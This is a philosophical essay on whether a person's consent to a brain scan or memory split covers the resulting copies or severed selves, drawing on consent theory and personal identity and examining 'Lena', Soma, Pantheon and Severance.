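# Whether a Person's Consent Can License the Use of Their Copies

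## What consent does, and what copying and splitting change

A man agrees to let researchers scan his brain. They keep the scan, and years later other people run it on a computer as a thinking mind and put that mind to work.

This is roughly the situation in "Lena", a short story by the writer qntm. Three other works of science fiction use variations of it: the video game *Soma*, the animated series *Pantheon* and the television drama *Severance*. In each, one person agrees to a procedure, and a second mind, or at least a later and altered one, bears the consequences. Whether the agreement gives anyone the right to use that second mind is partly a question about consent and partly one about personal identity, the philosophical problem of what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another.

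The *original* is the person who exists before the scan or split and gives consent. A *copy* is a mind run from a scan of the original, and it starts with the original's memories and character. A *separated self* is a stream of consciousness in the original's body that has no access to the original's memories. In *Severance*, the two sides of such a split are the *innie*, who exists only at work, and the *outie*, who exists everywhere else.

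### Consent as a release

By consenting, a person permits others to do what would otherwise wrong that person. *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* (Healey 2018) explains this using claim-rights, which are rights that put other people under a duty to whoever holds them. A woman has a claim-right over who touches her body, so a trainee hairdresser who wants to practise on her has a duty to her not to touch her hair. If he cut it without her consent, she could complain about him and resent him in a way that no bystander could. Her consent cancels his duty and removes that complaint.

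But she has lost only that one. In another of Healey's examples, a woman lets a man eat her salad after he has promised a third person not to touch it. If he eats it, he doesn't wrong the woman, but he wrongs the third person just as much as before. Consent can also leave in place some duties to the person who consents. If a patient tells a surgeon that either of two operations will do, and the surgeon performs the second while believing the first to be much better for the patient, she breaches her duty of care and wrongs the patient. So a company that has scanned a man's brain and holds his signed consent form may be able to answer only one of his complaints.

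The release works only if the consent is valid, and most thinking about validity comes from medicine and medical research. The person consenting has to be competent, which O'Neil (2018), in *Consent in Clinical Research*, explains as being able to make the decision that best reflects one's own values. Competence varies with the decision. An adult may be competent to choose a treatment but not an equally complicated experiment, if he doesn't understand the difference between care and research.

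The consenter also has to know what he is agreeing to. Nobody knows every fact about an act in advance, so the question is how much he must know. *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes three tests courts have used for this: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and what the particular patient would find pertinent given her own, possibly eccentric, values.

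Duress can also invalidate consent. Dougherty (2019) points out that a person who agrees to a haircut under duress has not released the hairdresser from anything. Most philosophers understand coercion as a threat to leave someone seriously worse off than she is, or than she should be, unless she consents. A grim situation is not by itself a threat. *Should You Upload Your Mind?* (Gäb 2023) opens with a man inviting a dying patient to sign up for a brain scan. The patient may feel that he has no choice, but so does someone with cancer who accepts chemotherapy because the alternative is death, and O'Neil thinks that person's consent is plainly still voluntary. If the dying man's consent is flawed, the problem is probably what he was told or what he agreed to.

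Consent also has a scope, which is the range of actions it permits. Permission to operate on an ear does not cover operating on a leg, and lending a friend your car does not permit the friend's brother to drive it. Time also limits consent, though less clearly. *The Scope of Consent*, a reference entry on the subject, describes a person who asks another for a kiss, hears an eager yes, runs out of the room and returns twenty years later to collect it. Almost nobody would think the yes still held, though it is hard to say when it lapsed. A stored brain scan could be used much more than twenty years after the person consented.

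Last, a person can normally withdraw consent. A competent adult who refuses a substantial medical intervention makes it impermissible, even if she agreed to it several times before changing her mind, and research subjects have a specific right to leave a study at any point. Some philosophers suspect that people cannot give up this power. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry compares the right not to enter a clinical trial that one can never leave with the right not to become a slave, which we treat as inalienable. Simmons (1998) notes in *Consent* that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, however freely someone made it.

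### Whose duties a person can cancel

The woman with the salad could not release the man from his promise to somebody else. In general, a person's consent can release others only from duties they owe to that person. One reason for this limit is that people may consent for good reasons or bad ones, to impress a boss or on a whim, without having to justify themselves to anybody. That freedom is tolerable because people who use it carelessly give up their own protection, not someone else's.

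Healey includes an exception in his definition, which says that valid consent cancels a duty that someone owes to the consenter *or to the consenter's ward*. Consent for a ward is proxy consent, which one person gives on behalf of another who cannot give it. Parents give it for small children, and relatives or appointed surrogates give it for adults who have lost the capacity to decide. Healey leaves open how anyone comes to hold this power, which he calls a difficult question.

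Authority to consent for someone else, where it exists, has limits that ordinary consent does not. A parent can permit treatment of her own child but not of other people's children. In clinical practice, a proxy may rarely accept a net risk to the patient for other people's benefit; O'Neil mentions kidney donation as an exception. Medical research exposes some people who cannot consent to small risks for the sake of others, but even there the surrogate's permission usually counts only as long as the subject goes along with it. A subject too impaired to consent may still be able to refuse, because refusal requires less capacity than valid consent. Even in the accepted cases, O'Neil finds it puzzling how a parent's permission could waive the child's own right against bearing risks for strangers.

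Whether the original's consent covers a copy or a separated self depends on whether that copy or self is the same person as the original. If it is, the original has consented for himself. If it is someone else, the agreement is valid only as proxy consent. It helps to look at what the procedures do before deciding which case applies.

### Three procedures

A *non-destructive scan* leaves the original person alive alongside the copy. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagined a more advanced form of today's brain imaging, detailed enough to record the activity of neurons and synapses without opening the skull, but noted that no such technology was expected soon. After the scan, the person goes home. When someone runs the copy, it remembers lying down in the scanner and finds itself somewhere else.

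A *destructive scan* kills the original. In the version Chalmers describes, technicians freeze the brain and record, layer by layer, where the neurons are and how they connect. They then load the result into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. The original and the copy can never meet, but the scan is a file that its owner can run many times.

The procedure in *Severance* divides memory within one brain, so that the outie remembers nothing of the office and the innie remembers nothing else. It produces no file or second brain, and the innie is not a copy. A copy has all the original's memories up to the moment of the scan, whereas the innie has the outie's skills and temperament but no life history. It can read and reason, but it does not know where it grew up or that it ever agreed to anything. The innie and outie also take turns, while a copy and a surviving original live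 at the same time. Philosophers have already asked how many people one body contains in real cases. Some hold that when surgeons cut the main connections between the brain's hemispheres, two people come to share one organism. Some hold that a human being with multiple personality could contain two or more thinking beings. Both claims have sceptics, as *Personal Identity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes.

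All this raises a moral question about the copy only if the copy is someone who can be wronged. Biological theorists of consciousness think a computer could never be conscious. Chalmers leans the other way, largely because of a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. If the resulting brain were not conscious, consciousness would have to either vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade while the person sincerely reported that nothing had changed. He finds both hard to believe. The stories assume that their copies are conscious, and the rest of this discussion does too.

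### Exact likeness, continuity and branching

Two things can be exactly alike without being the same thing. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. Chalmers would survive if someone killed the twin. If someone killed Chalmers instead, he would be dead, though the twin's survival might be some comfort. The twin is *qualitatively identical* to Chalmers, which means exactly similar, but not *numerically identical* to him, which means one and the same thing, as the morning star and the evening star are one planet. Everyday speech blurs this distinction. When a family says that an illness has made their father a different person, they mean that he has changed, and he must still exist to have changed.

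The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid showed that an old and natural account of personal identity, based on memory, leads to a contradiction. On this account, a person now is numerically identical to whoever had the experiences they remember. Suppose a boy steals apples. At forty, as an officer, he remembers the theft. At eighty, as a general, he remembers being the officer but has forgotten the theft. By the memory test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy, which is impossible.

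Later philosophers repaired the idea. Besides memory, they count intentions that a person later carries out, lasting beliefs and desires, and similarity of character. They call two stages of a life *strongly connected* when a significant number of these links run directly between them. *Psychological continuity* is a chain of overlapping strong connections. The general has no direct memory of the apples, but he belongs to the same chain as the boy.

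On its first day, a copy seems continuous with the original in nearly every respect, provided that a scanner is the right kind of cause to carry a mind from one place to another. Philosophers who favour continuity disagree about whether it is. The innie's case is less clear because character and know-how carry over but memory does not, and nobody has settled how many links make a "significant number".

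The main problem with treating psychological continuity as sufficient for identity is that continuity can branch. After the non-destructive scan, both the man who walks home (B) and the copy (C) are psychologically continuous with the original (O). If continuity were enough for identity, then O = B and O = C. Because identity is symmetric and transitive, it would follow that B = C. But B is at home, C is in a computer, and either could die without the other, so they are not identical. At least one of the first two equations must therefore be false, and if continuity is all that matters, it is hard to see why it should be one rather than the other.

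Most people would keep O = B. Chalmers calls the two survivors BioDave and DigiDave, and observes that we naturally take BioDave to be Dave, with Dave's friends and possessions. He then asks why killing BioDave during the scan should turn DigiDave into Dave. A common repair adds the condition that a later person is the earlier one only if nobody else is continuous with the earlier one at the same time. This makes the account consistent, but it implies that, if copying preserves continuity, a scan that does the man no physical harm ends his existence as soon as someone runs the copy. The condition also has an odd result for destructive scans, since the first copy is the original only until a technician starts a second one in another building, after which neither copy is the original.

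### Two questions that are easy to run together

Reid thought of identity as "the foundation of all rights and obligations". This view has strong intuitive appeal, and it suggests that whether an agreement covers a copy depends only on whether the copy is the person who signed it. If the copy is someone else, the signer agreed on a stranger's behalf.

Whether a copy is the same person as the original does not by itself settle whether the original's consent covers the copy. As *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, puts it, a criterion of identity has no direct implications for what anyone ought to do, because what is the case does not by itself settle what ought to be. A patient who agrees to an operation on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday is the same person on both days, but the surgeon may not operate. If she had instead lost the capacity to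 decide by Tuesday, what she wrote on Monday might well govern her treatment. The force of her earlier agreement differs between these cases even though her identity does not. Conversely, a mother and her small child are two people, yet the mother's signature can permit the child's operation.

The later self may not be the same person as the original, and even if it is, the earlier agreement may no longer bind it. A company that proved its copy was the man who signed the consent form would still have to explain why he can no longer change his mind.

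## Lena, Soma and Pantheon: people who agreed to be scanned

Miguel Acevedo, Simon Jarrett and David Kim each freely agreed to a brain scan. In all three stories, someone later used the scan in a way its subject had not agreed to. A fourth character, Vinod Chanda, never agreed to anything, but he was treated similarly enough to David that comparing them shows how much David's agreement could have justified.

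### Miguel Acevedo

qntm published "Lena" in January 2021. The story takes the form of an encyclopedia article about a computer file, a scan of the brain of a neurology graduate called Miguel Acevedo. Researchers at a university laboratory in New Mexico made it on 1 August 2031. It was the first brain scan that anyone could run as a working mind without a crash. The procedure was non-destructive, and Acevedo lived for another forty-two years.

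"Lena" reproduces no consent form and does not say who proposed the scan, but Acevedo was plainly willing. When started, his copy is cheerful and curious, and guesses that it is about to take part in one of the experiments planned for the coming weeks or months. That guess is the best evidence in the story that Acevedo thought he was agreeing to research that would be done soon, in a programme he understood. The researchers won honours, and Acevedo benefited too when *Time* magazine named him and his copy joint Persons of the Year.

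For a long time Acevedo seemed to keep control. Between 2031 and 2049 the file was duplicated more than eighty times for other research organisations, each time with express permission from Acevedo or, from 2043, from a legal body he had founded to manage the rights to his image. No other character in these works has such a careful arrangement. But it was designed to get Acevedo's permission, and the story doesn't mention anyone asking the copy. The copy couldn't remember giving these permissions either, because its memories stop at the scan and the permissions all came later.

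By the mid-2040s laboratories had less use for the file because they had newer scans, some from people who set looser terms and some from people scanned against their will. In 2049 it became known that people were sharing Acevedo's file widely and experimenting on it without his permission. His attempts to stop them made matters worse, because a series of American courts ruled that he had no right to control how others used his brain image. It became the most widely copied brain scan in the world. Operators now use the copies for menial and industrial work as well as research, and get them to cooperate partly by lying to them about the date. Millions run at any moment, and together the copies have experienced more than 150 billion years.

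Late in life, Acevedo called being uploaded the greatest mistake he had ever made. He wanted every copy deleted, but this had not happened when he died in 2073.

qntm does not give the courts' reasons, and a good deal depends on them. If the file is only data, the rulings are harsh but of a familiar kind, about who controls a recording. If each running copy is a person distinct from Acevedo, the courts were right that he had no authority over its life. But then he never had the authority to hand it to eighty laboratories either, and the people who run it today have permission from nobody. His last wish runs into the same trouble. Deleting every copy would end millions of lives that began as his, and if those lives belong to other people, he has no more right to end them than to put them to work.

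His objection also could not work as an ordinary withdrawal from research. Researchers cannot dose a subject who has left a drug trial, but Acevedo's departure would not stop the experiments, because the experimenters needed only the file. In practice, his permission had mattered only while the people holding the file chose to ask for it.

The title refers to the "Lenna" photograph, which engineers long used to test image software. A year after the story, qntm explained in an essay called "'Lena' Isn't About Uploading" that he was also thinking of how businesses already treat people. In the story's world, he wrote, a company can hide the humanity of its whole workforce behind a software interface and no longer has to think about pensions, lunch breaks or even wages. In *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, vm70 (2023) agreed with the essay and listed among its references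 a *Time* report on Kenyan workers who earned about two dollars an hour making ChatGPT safer. If qntm is right about his own story, a better-drafted agreement would not have saved Acevedo's copies, because the people who wanted free labour were already using the file without permission before any court said they could.

### Simon Jarrett

Acevedo had four decades to change his mind, but Simon Jarrett, the main character of the 2015 horror game *Soma*, died a month after his scan.

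Simon worked in a bookshop in Toronto. In April 2015 a driver ran a red light and hit the car he was in, killing his friend Ashley and leaving him with brain damage and bleeding inside the skull. According to TheGamer, a games website, doctors gave him a few months to live, and an experimental research programme offered him a chance of a couple of decades. David Munshi, who ran the scan, emailed him to arrange a session that weekend. According to the *Timeline of events in SOMA*, a chronology compiled largely from the game's recordings and documents, Munshi said he would scan Simon's brain, run simulations on the scan and use them to design a treatment.

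The scan was meant to benefit Simon by letting researchers quickly try many possible cures on a simulation without trying any of them on him. The game does not establish that these first simulations were conscious. If they were, even the use Simon had clearly authorised put another mind through medical experiments for his sake. *SOMA and I* (2018), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), observes that anyone who knows the philosophical literature on uploading can see where the plot is heading, but Simon couldn't, and he appears to have given no thought to the copy.

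Munshi did little to prompt Simon. According to Bullet Points Monthly (2024), a magazine of games criticism, Simon learns only when he arrives that Munshi is a doctoral student working on his thesis. The scan took place on a Saturday in an otherwise empty building. Munshi promised that it would hurt "about as much as getting your picture taken", which was true for the original Simon, who got up afterwards and went home. On 20 May the two met again to discuss the treatment plan, which amounted to some changes in diet and some exercise. The plan did not save Simon, who died on 1 June.

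Shortly before his death, Simon made a second agreement, which let Munshi keep the scan after Simon died. According to the timeline, he agreed to this so that the scan would be of some use in future research and a part of him could live on. According to TheGamer, Simon himself asked Munshi to store the scan so that it might help other people. The difference matters because a dying patient might have felt pressured if Munshi raised the subject, whereas a scan that Simon offered was more like a gift. In both accounts the purpose was to help others through research, and in neither does Simon agree that somebody could wake him up.

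Simon's hope that a part of him would live on is the best evidence for the other side, because it suggests he might have been glad to learn that his mind would run again. But he might have meant it the way families do when they donate a relative's organs, without imagining that the relative will wake up in someone else's body. His words don't make clear which he meant, and by the time the question mattered he had been dead for almost ninety years, so no one could ask him.

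In the meantime researchers had used his scan as a template for artificial intelligence. In 2104 the scan was stored on the computers of Pathos-II, a research station on the Atlantic sea floor. A comet had destroyed life on the Earth's surface the year before, and the WAU, the AI that controlled the station, was trying to preserve humanity by any means. The WAU loaded Simon's scan into the modified corpse of a crew member in a diving suit. No researcher decided to run this copy, and nobody who had dealt with Simon was alive to be asked.

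The copy wakes up confused, with its last memory of Munshi's scanner, and wonders whether somebody is playing a joke. It does not remember the failed treatment or the conversation in which Simon gave the scan away, because both came after 2 May. That conversation explains why the scan still existed, but if anyone told the copy that it had agreed to all this, it could answer that it remembers agreeing only to a treatment for a head injury.

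Some of what the copy goes through does not depend on how anyone treats it. Sawa (2025), in *Beastly Humans, Fragmented Minds*, argues that Simon cannot be happy in his new condition because his body does not match his sense of himself and because he knows he is not the original Simon. If Sawa is right, part of the harm came from running the scan at all, and neither good treatment nor a promise to Simon in 2015 that researchers would look after his data would have prevented it.

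### Scans made for the copy's own good

*Soma* also has characters who agreed to be scanned for the sake of the copies. After the comet, Catherine Chun, an engineer on the station, proposed to save humanity by putting digital copies of the crew into the ARK, a simulated world that would travel through space on a small satellite. She scanned herself in July 2103 and about thirty colleagues over the next two months. Their reasons varied. Robin Bass thought the project was very important, while Ian Pedersen admitted it was at least something to do.

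The crew knew that the scans would become running minds, and the plan was to give those minds a pleasant place to live. If the copies are other people, the crew's agreement might count as a kind of proxy consent. It seems closer to a parent's decision about a child's treatment than Simon's second agreement does, because Simon gave up his scan for the good of others. It is unclear whether anyone can consent on behalf of a person who does not yet exist, but the crew were at least trying to choose well for the copies.

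Some of the people who agreed to be scanned expected to *be* the copies. Mark Sarang told Catherine that people could "go on living through the reality of continuity", and he killed himself on the day of his scan. The *Timeline of events in SOMA* records seven suicides among the people she scanned, and the deaths eventually stopped the project. Sarang seems to have acted on something like the rule that a later mind is the same person as an earlier one only if nobody else has an equal claim to be that person. Once his body was dead, only the copy would have that claim. If he was wrong about identity, he died for nothing, and the ARK would carry a different person with his memories.

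The WAU copied crew members without asking for their consent. Catherine came to suspect that it had been stealing scans through the pilot seats, which the crew used to operate machinery remotely. The timeline tentatively dates Carl Semken's scan to a repair job in January 2103, after which he reported unusual nausea. The WAU put copies of crew members into robots, and Simon meets several that believe they are still human.

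Later in the game, Simon's copy agrees to be copied too. He needs a stronger body to reach the deepest part of the station, and he thinks Catherine, who by now is also a copy, will move his mind into one. The new Simon then hears the old one still talking, conscious in the old body, and has to choose whether to kill him or leave him there. At the end, just before the ARK launches, Catherine copies herself and Simon onto it. The Simon who agreed to this finds himself still in his seat on the sea floor, furious and alone, while another Simon wakes up in a sunlit landscape.

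Soma reverses the outcome of "Lena", where Acevedo went home and his copies went to work. In Soma, the copy gets the good outcome and the one who agreed is left behind. Simon is angry at the end on his own behalf, because he was led to expect that he would be the one who woke up on the ARK. His complaint would stand even if nobody ever mistreated the copy.

### David Kim and Vinod Chanda

*Pantheon*, a series Craig Silverstein created from short stories by Ken Liu, ran for two seasons in 2022 and 2023. In the series, uploading kills the person scanned. David Kim, a programmer at the technology company Logorhythms, is forty-three and terminally ill when Peter Waxman, a friend who heads the company's research, recruits him for its secret uploading project. David agrees to be scanned. The upload works, but the company tells his wife, Ellen, that it failed. Logorhythms wipes the upload's memory,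 confines it and puts it to work.

The series supports describing David both as a volunteer for uploading and as a victim of forced labour afterwards. He signed up to be uploaded, as is clear from what Ellen tells their daughter, Maddie, in the second episode. The series does not show him agreeing to be cut off from his family, lose his memories or work in captivity. He was dying and had a wife and a young daughter, so he presumably hoped that uploading would let him stay with them in some form. The company used his agreement to get the upload, then kept him from his family.

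The lie to Ellen is evidence that David had not accepted the rest. If Logorhythms had his permission to put the upload to work, it could have told his widow so. The company had other reasons for secrecy, since the technology was valuable and some of the industry's work was illegal. But it told the same lie about Laurie Lowell, its first successful upload, whose husband also believed that the procedure had failed. In both cases the lie kept away the people most likely to ask how the upload was doing. Wiping David's memory also kept the upload from objecting to any breach of the terms, because it did not know what it had agreed to.

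Two years after David's death, Maddie starts receiving messages entirely in emojis and works out that they come from her father. When Ellen learns that Logorhythms has kept something of David, she asks the company to destroy it. The company refuses, but hands the upload over after Maddie shuts down its systems with a device the Lowells have given her. At first Ellen will not speak to the upload, but she eventually accepts it as a friend, though not as her husband. If Logorhythms had done as she asked, it would have destroyed the mind she later befriended. Nobody had consulted the upload about her request either, though she had meant to protect David and, as his widow, might seem the natural person to speak for him.

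Vinod Chanda is an engineer at a rival company, Alliance Telecom. His boss, Ajit Prasad, has him kidnapped and scanned as punishment for meeting competitors to talk about uploading. The scan kills him. His upload then works under observation, repeating the same stretch of time with no memory of dying, until earlier victims of Prasad's experiments help it recover its memory and escape. In revenge, it burns down Prasad's house with Prasad and his family inside.

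Nothing Chanda did licensed any of this, whether or not his upload is him. Prasad either killed Chanda's body and enslaved him or, if the upload is somebody new, murdered Chanda and enslaved another person. That makes Chanda a useful comparison for David. Both men died in the scan, both uploads lost memories, and both worked as prisoners for a company that gained from their labour. David's agreement makes an obvious difference to the first of these, the scan. Even if the technicians should have refused, performing a fatal procedure on a dying man at his wish is very different from what Prasad's people did to Chanda.

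After the scan, the two cases are hard to tell apart. If Prasad wronged Chanda's upload by confining it and editing its memory, then Logorhythms wronged David's upload too, unless David's signature covered the treatment of the resulting mind as well as the procedure. A defender of Logorhythms has to explain how it did. Chanda's upload is alive only because of what Prasad did, and few people would say that gives Prasad a right to its work. So it isn't enough to argue that David would have died anyway and that a confined life is better than none.

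The work also does lasting damage, because a flaw in the technology erodes an upload's mind as it uses its processing power. By the second season, a young programmer has built a new digital mind from what remains of David's and Laurie's.

### The four cases compared

Only Acevedo could ever have objected as the original, because the other three died before anyone used their copies in the ways at issue here. Their silence isn't evidence that they would have approved.

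| | Miguel Acevedo | Simon Jarrett | David Kim | Vinod Chanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | "Lena" | *Soma* | *Pantheon* | *Pantheon* |
| **Scan** | Non-destructive | Non-destructive | Destructive | Destructive |
| **What he agreed to** | A scan for research, then duplicates for other laboratories | A scan to plan his own treatment, then storage for research | Being uploaded as he was dying | Nothing |
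| **Who wanted it** | The story does not say who proposed the scan | Munshi proposed the scan; accounts differ on who proposed storing it | His employer, through a friend | His boss, as a punishment |
| **What became of the copy** | Millions of copies in research and industry, most of them run without his permission | A template for AI; the WAU woke it in a corpse in 2104 | Confined, memory wiped, put to work; his daughter recovered it | Confined and put to work in a loop; it escaped |
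| **Who gained** | Researchers, then anyone who wanted free labour | Munshi and later AI researchers | Logorhythms | Alliance Telecom, until the escape |
| **Did the original object later?** | Yes, and the courts ruled against him | No; he died a month after the scan | He could not; the scan killed him | He never agreed, and the scan killed him |

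## Severance: the worker who never signed

Dan Erickson's television series *Severance* began in 2022 and has run for two seasons. It follows office workers who have let their employer, the biotechnology company Lumon Industries, put a chip in their brain. The chip separates the innie, who works on the basement floor, from the outie, who lives the rest of the person's life. Unlike Miguel Acevedo, who lost control of his scan, an outie keeps control of the innie and could resign any day, though few do because they feel none of the work.

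### How the split works

The surgery takes place in season 1, episode 2. The patient is awake while a technician drills through her skull and leaves a small capsule deep in her brain. From then on, her location normally determines which self is conscious. As the elevator goes down to the severed floor, the outie's awareness stops and the innie's begins, and on the way up they switch back. Going through a door to the stairwell has the same effect.

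A new innie's first experience is a survey of five questions (season 1, episode 1). Helly R. cannot give her name, the state where she was born or the colour of her mother's eyes, though she can name a state, Delaware. Mark S., the colleague reading out the questions, tells her that this is a perfect score. She can still speak and still has her temper, and she soon throws a speaker at his head. Her general knowledge is patchier. *Severing the Academic Mind* (2025) notes that in the season two finale Helly knows that there is an equator but not whether it is a continent. Irving, an older colleague, tells her in the first season that it is "an unnatural state for a person to have no history", which the New Statesman (2025) quotes in its review.

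Innies also never experience going home. Mark advises Helly to focus on the effects of sleep, because she will never experience sleep itself. In season 1, episode 4, her supervisor, Milchick, punishes her by making her read out an apology until he believes she means it. At 5:15 he takes her to the elevator and says he will see her tomorrow. The doors close and open again, and she is in different clothes, about to continue the punishment. Her outie has had a night off, but Helly has had no break. She reads the apology 1,072 times in all.

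Lumon can also wake an innie outside the office. In episode 6 Milchick wakes Dylan, another of Helly's colleagues, at home to ask where he has hidden a card, and a small boy runs in calling him Daddy. Until then Dylan's innie did not know he had a son. Milchick later explains that this is an emergency measure called the Overtime Contingency. Dylan complains that nobody had told the innies it was possible.

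### Helly's first day

Helly's outie is Helena Eagan, a member of the family that runs Lumon, but Helly does not learn this until the end of the first season. On her first day she knows only that she wants to leave. Mark takes her to the stairwell, where she walks through the door three times and each time finds herself walking back in.

The next episode shows the same events from Helena's side of the door. She keeps appearing in the stairwell, where Milchick is waiting to send her back. According to Metawitches' *Severance Season 1 Episode 2* (2022), a fan recap, she asks him, "I don't want to be in there, do I?" He replies that she is learning that she does, and she goes back through the door. Helena knew within hours of the operation that her innie was trying to get out, whatever she had understood beforehand.

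Lumon waits until after this to show Helly the video that Helena recorded about two hours earlier. Metawitches' *Severance Season 1 Episode 1* (2022) gives the statement in full. Helena says that she has "of my own free accord, elected to undergo the procedure", consents to having her memories split between work and private life, and accepts that the change is "comprehensive and irreversible". She describes what will happen to *her* memories, but does not mention that someone will wake up on a table with no memories, or what that person may do if she dislikes the job.

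Some of what Helena accepts turns out to be wrong. Reghabi, the surgeon who implanted Mark's chip, has rejoined the memories of Mark's friend Petey, so the split can be reversed, although Petey dies soon afterwards. Helena also acknowledges that her access to her memories will be "spatially dictated", which is hard to reconcile with Lumon's power to wake an innie in its outie's house. The series does not show the rest of the paperwork, which may include terms that protect Lumon.

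Mark tries to comfort Helly after the video by telling her, "Every time you find yourself here, it's because you chose to ..." according to Severance Wiki's *Good News About Hell*. This is true if "you" means the woman on the screen, but the Helly he is talking to has spent the morning choosing to leave.

### Helly's resignation

In season 1, episode 2, Helly asks whether she can quit. Mark says she can ask to resign, but her outie decides. He and Dylan agree that outies almost always refuse. Mark adds that quitting would in effect kill her, since she exists only at Lumon. Helly doesn't see why she should want to prolong a life she hates. She tries to carry a note out in the elevator, but detectors pick up the writing and set off an alarm. In episode 3 she learns that her request has been refused.

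In episode 4 Helly takes a paper cutter into the office of Harmony Cobel, who runs the floor, and threatens to cut off her own fingers unless someone films her resignation. This is the only kind of leverage an innie has that a copy lacks, because the fingers are also Helena's. Cobel sends for a camera. Helly steps into the elevator with her message and, after what seems to her a moment, steps out with the reply.

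Severance Wiki's *The You You Are* transcribes the video in which Helena tells Helly, "I am a person. You are not." Helena denies the request, saying that she makes the decisions. She warns that if Helly ever harms her fingers, she will keep Helly alive long enough to regret it. At the end of the episode, Helly tries to hang herself in the elevator.

Helly survives, and Helena wakes up in hospital. Mark assumes in episode 5 that Lumon will now let Helly go, but Cobel tells him that her outie does not intend to resign and that Helly will be back at her desk in a few days. Helena can no longer suppose that her innie merely dislikes the work. When Helly returns, she tells Mark that she asked to leave and was told she wasn't a person. "My own self told me that," she says in Severance Wiki's *The Grim Barbarity of Optics and Design (Transcript)*. Although she calls Helena her own self, Helly regards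 her as an enemy and wants her to wake up dying and know who did it.

Helena describes the arrangement differently in public. In a film shown at Lumon's gala in episode 9, she says she would never ask the workers to do anything she would not do herself. She says she took a severed job because it sounded "freaking awesome", according to the transcript in Severance Wiki's *Helly*. To claim credit for the job, Helena has to count Helly's work as her own, though she has told Helly that Helly is not a person.

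### Whether there is another Mark

Mark's outie, Mark Scout, was a history professor. He took the job after his wife, Gemma, apparently died in a car crash, because it gave him eight hours a day without grief. At a dinner party in season 1, episode 1, a guest says she might consider severance but would always wonder about "the other one". Mark tells her there is no other one and that he is the person who does the job. He has never experienced any of the work, so his claim depends on the idea that the work is his because his body does it and he chose to take the job.

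He defends the idea more aggressively in the next episode, when campaigners in the street accuse him of benefiting from forced labour. Mark asks whether people can imprison themselves, and whether one of the campaigners is a captive because his past self chose to walk him there. The question is fair, since everybody lives with decisions that an earlier self made. But the campaigner remembers his decision and can go home if he regrets it, while Mark's innie has no memory of the decision and cannot leave.

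In episode 7 Reghabi also insists that the innie is Mark, but she means it as a reproach. Telltale TV's *Severance Review* (2022) describes her as holding Mark responsible for his innie's birth. At the dinner party, the claim that there was only one Mark meant he had nobody else to worry about. Reghabi thinks that if the innie is Mark, Mark should care what happens to the innie at work.

The innie is less sure. In season 2, episode 1, he says that he and his outie are "the same-ish person" and calls the question "mushy". He is talking to a woman who appears to be Helly, and she replies that innies and outies are not the same and that the innies owe the outies nothing. Three episodes later, the show reveals that she was Helena, who had taken Helly's place to spy on the others. Her answer is therefore evidence of how Helena expects an innie to talk, and it is an odd one from the woman who made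 the video.

### Asking the innies

At the end of the first season, the innies use the Overtime Contingency to wake up outside and tell people how Lumon treats them. When they return in season 2, episode 1, Milchick tells them that each will choose whether to stay, "Not your outies, but you". Anyone who starts work by the end of the day will be treated as having chosen to stay, and he will send the rest to the surface.

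Irving wants to leave because he has discovered that Burt, a man he loved on the severed floor, has a partner outside, and he wants the pain to stop. Dylan objects furiously to the word "leaving" and persuades him to stay a little longer. The innies had a similar argument in the first season, when Burt retired. Burt's outie sent a cheerful video, his colleagues held a party, and Irving asked Milchick whether he was going to stand there and let Burt die.

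However, an innie who stops working may not be gone for good. Mark W., one of the replacements in the new season, comes from a branch that has closed. In Severance Wiki's *Hello, Ms. Cobel (Transcript)*, he says he had expected to be "permanently retired" and finds his return a nice surprise. An innie ends when nobody wakes it again, and it has no say in whether that happens.

Innies also cannot check what Lumon tells them. Milchick says that five months have passed since the revolt, but the next episode shows that only days have. His offer of a choice does not seem to have changed the rules much. Later in the season, Dylan's innie falls in love with Gretchen, his outie's wife, whom Lumon allows to visit him. In episode 9, she ends the visits and he asks to resign, but the request goes to his outie, as before.

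Dylan's outie turns him down, but his letter in the finale is far kinder than Helena's video. The outie is angry about Gretchen, but he understands why his innie fell for her, and he likes knowing that the innie is there. Dylan is visibly moved. His outie has treated him as somebody whose feelings count, which Helena never did for Helly, but his outie still decides whether he exists.

The same finale, episode 10, contains the only real negotiation between an innie and an outie. Mark's outie has learned that Gemma is alive and that Lumon is holding her below the severed floor. He cannot reach her himself, because down there he becomes his innie. In a cabin whose doorway triggers the switch, he records a video message and steps through. His innie watches it, records an answer and steps back.

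The outie apologises for what he has put his innie through and asks for help freeing Gemma. He supposes that the innie's life has been a nightmare, but the innie disagrees and asks what will happen to him and his friends if Lumon falls. The outie offers to have their memories rejoined so that they can share one life. But the innie has about two years of memories and the outie has decades, so the innie suspects that very little of him would be left. When the outie gets Helly's name wrong, the innie concludes that the outie has not thought much about the people who would disappear, and the conversation ends in anger.

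The outie asks only because, this time, he cannot get what he wants by deciding alone. The innie brings Gemma to the exit, and she gets out. She calls for her husband to follow, but the innie runs back to Helly. The outie had agreed to give up his working hours in return for his evenings, but he never agreed to let the innie stay behind while his wife left.

### Two selves who take turns

Acevedo agreed to his scan before any copy of him existed. Mark's outie also agrees to the operation before his innie exists, but the two then alternate, with the innie working on Monday, the outie driving home that evening, and the innie back at the desk on Tuesday. After that first agreement, neither is simply the earlier or the later self. If the most recent decision counted, the answer could change each time the elevator switched Mark from one to the other.

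Lumon controls what the outie knows, which weakens the case for treating his return each morning as better consent than one old signature, even though he could stop at any time. After Helly hits Mark with the speaker, Lumon tells his outie, in a card left in his car with a restaurant voucher, that he slipped while carrying boxes. He goes back to work the next week without knowing that a frightened woman had attacked him while trying to escape.

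He also has reasons not to ask. The outie gets the salary, and Lumon subsidises Mark's house. The innies get no wages, but they do get erasers, finger traps and, for the best worker of the quarter, a waffle party. When Irving dozes at his desk, Milchick tells him that the lost time will come out of his outie's pay.

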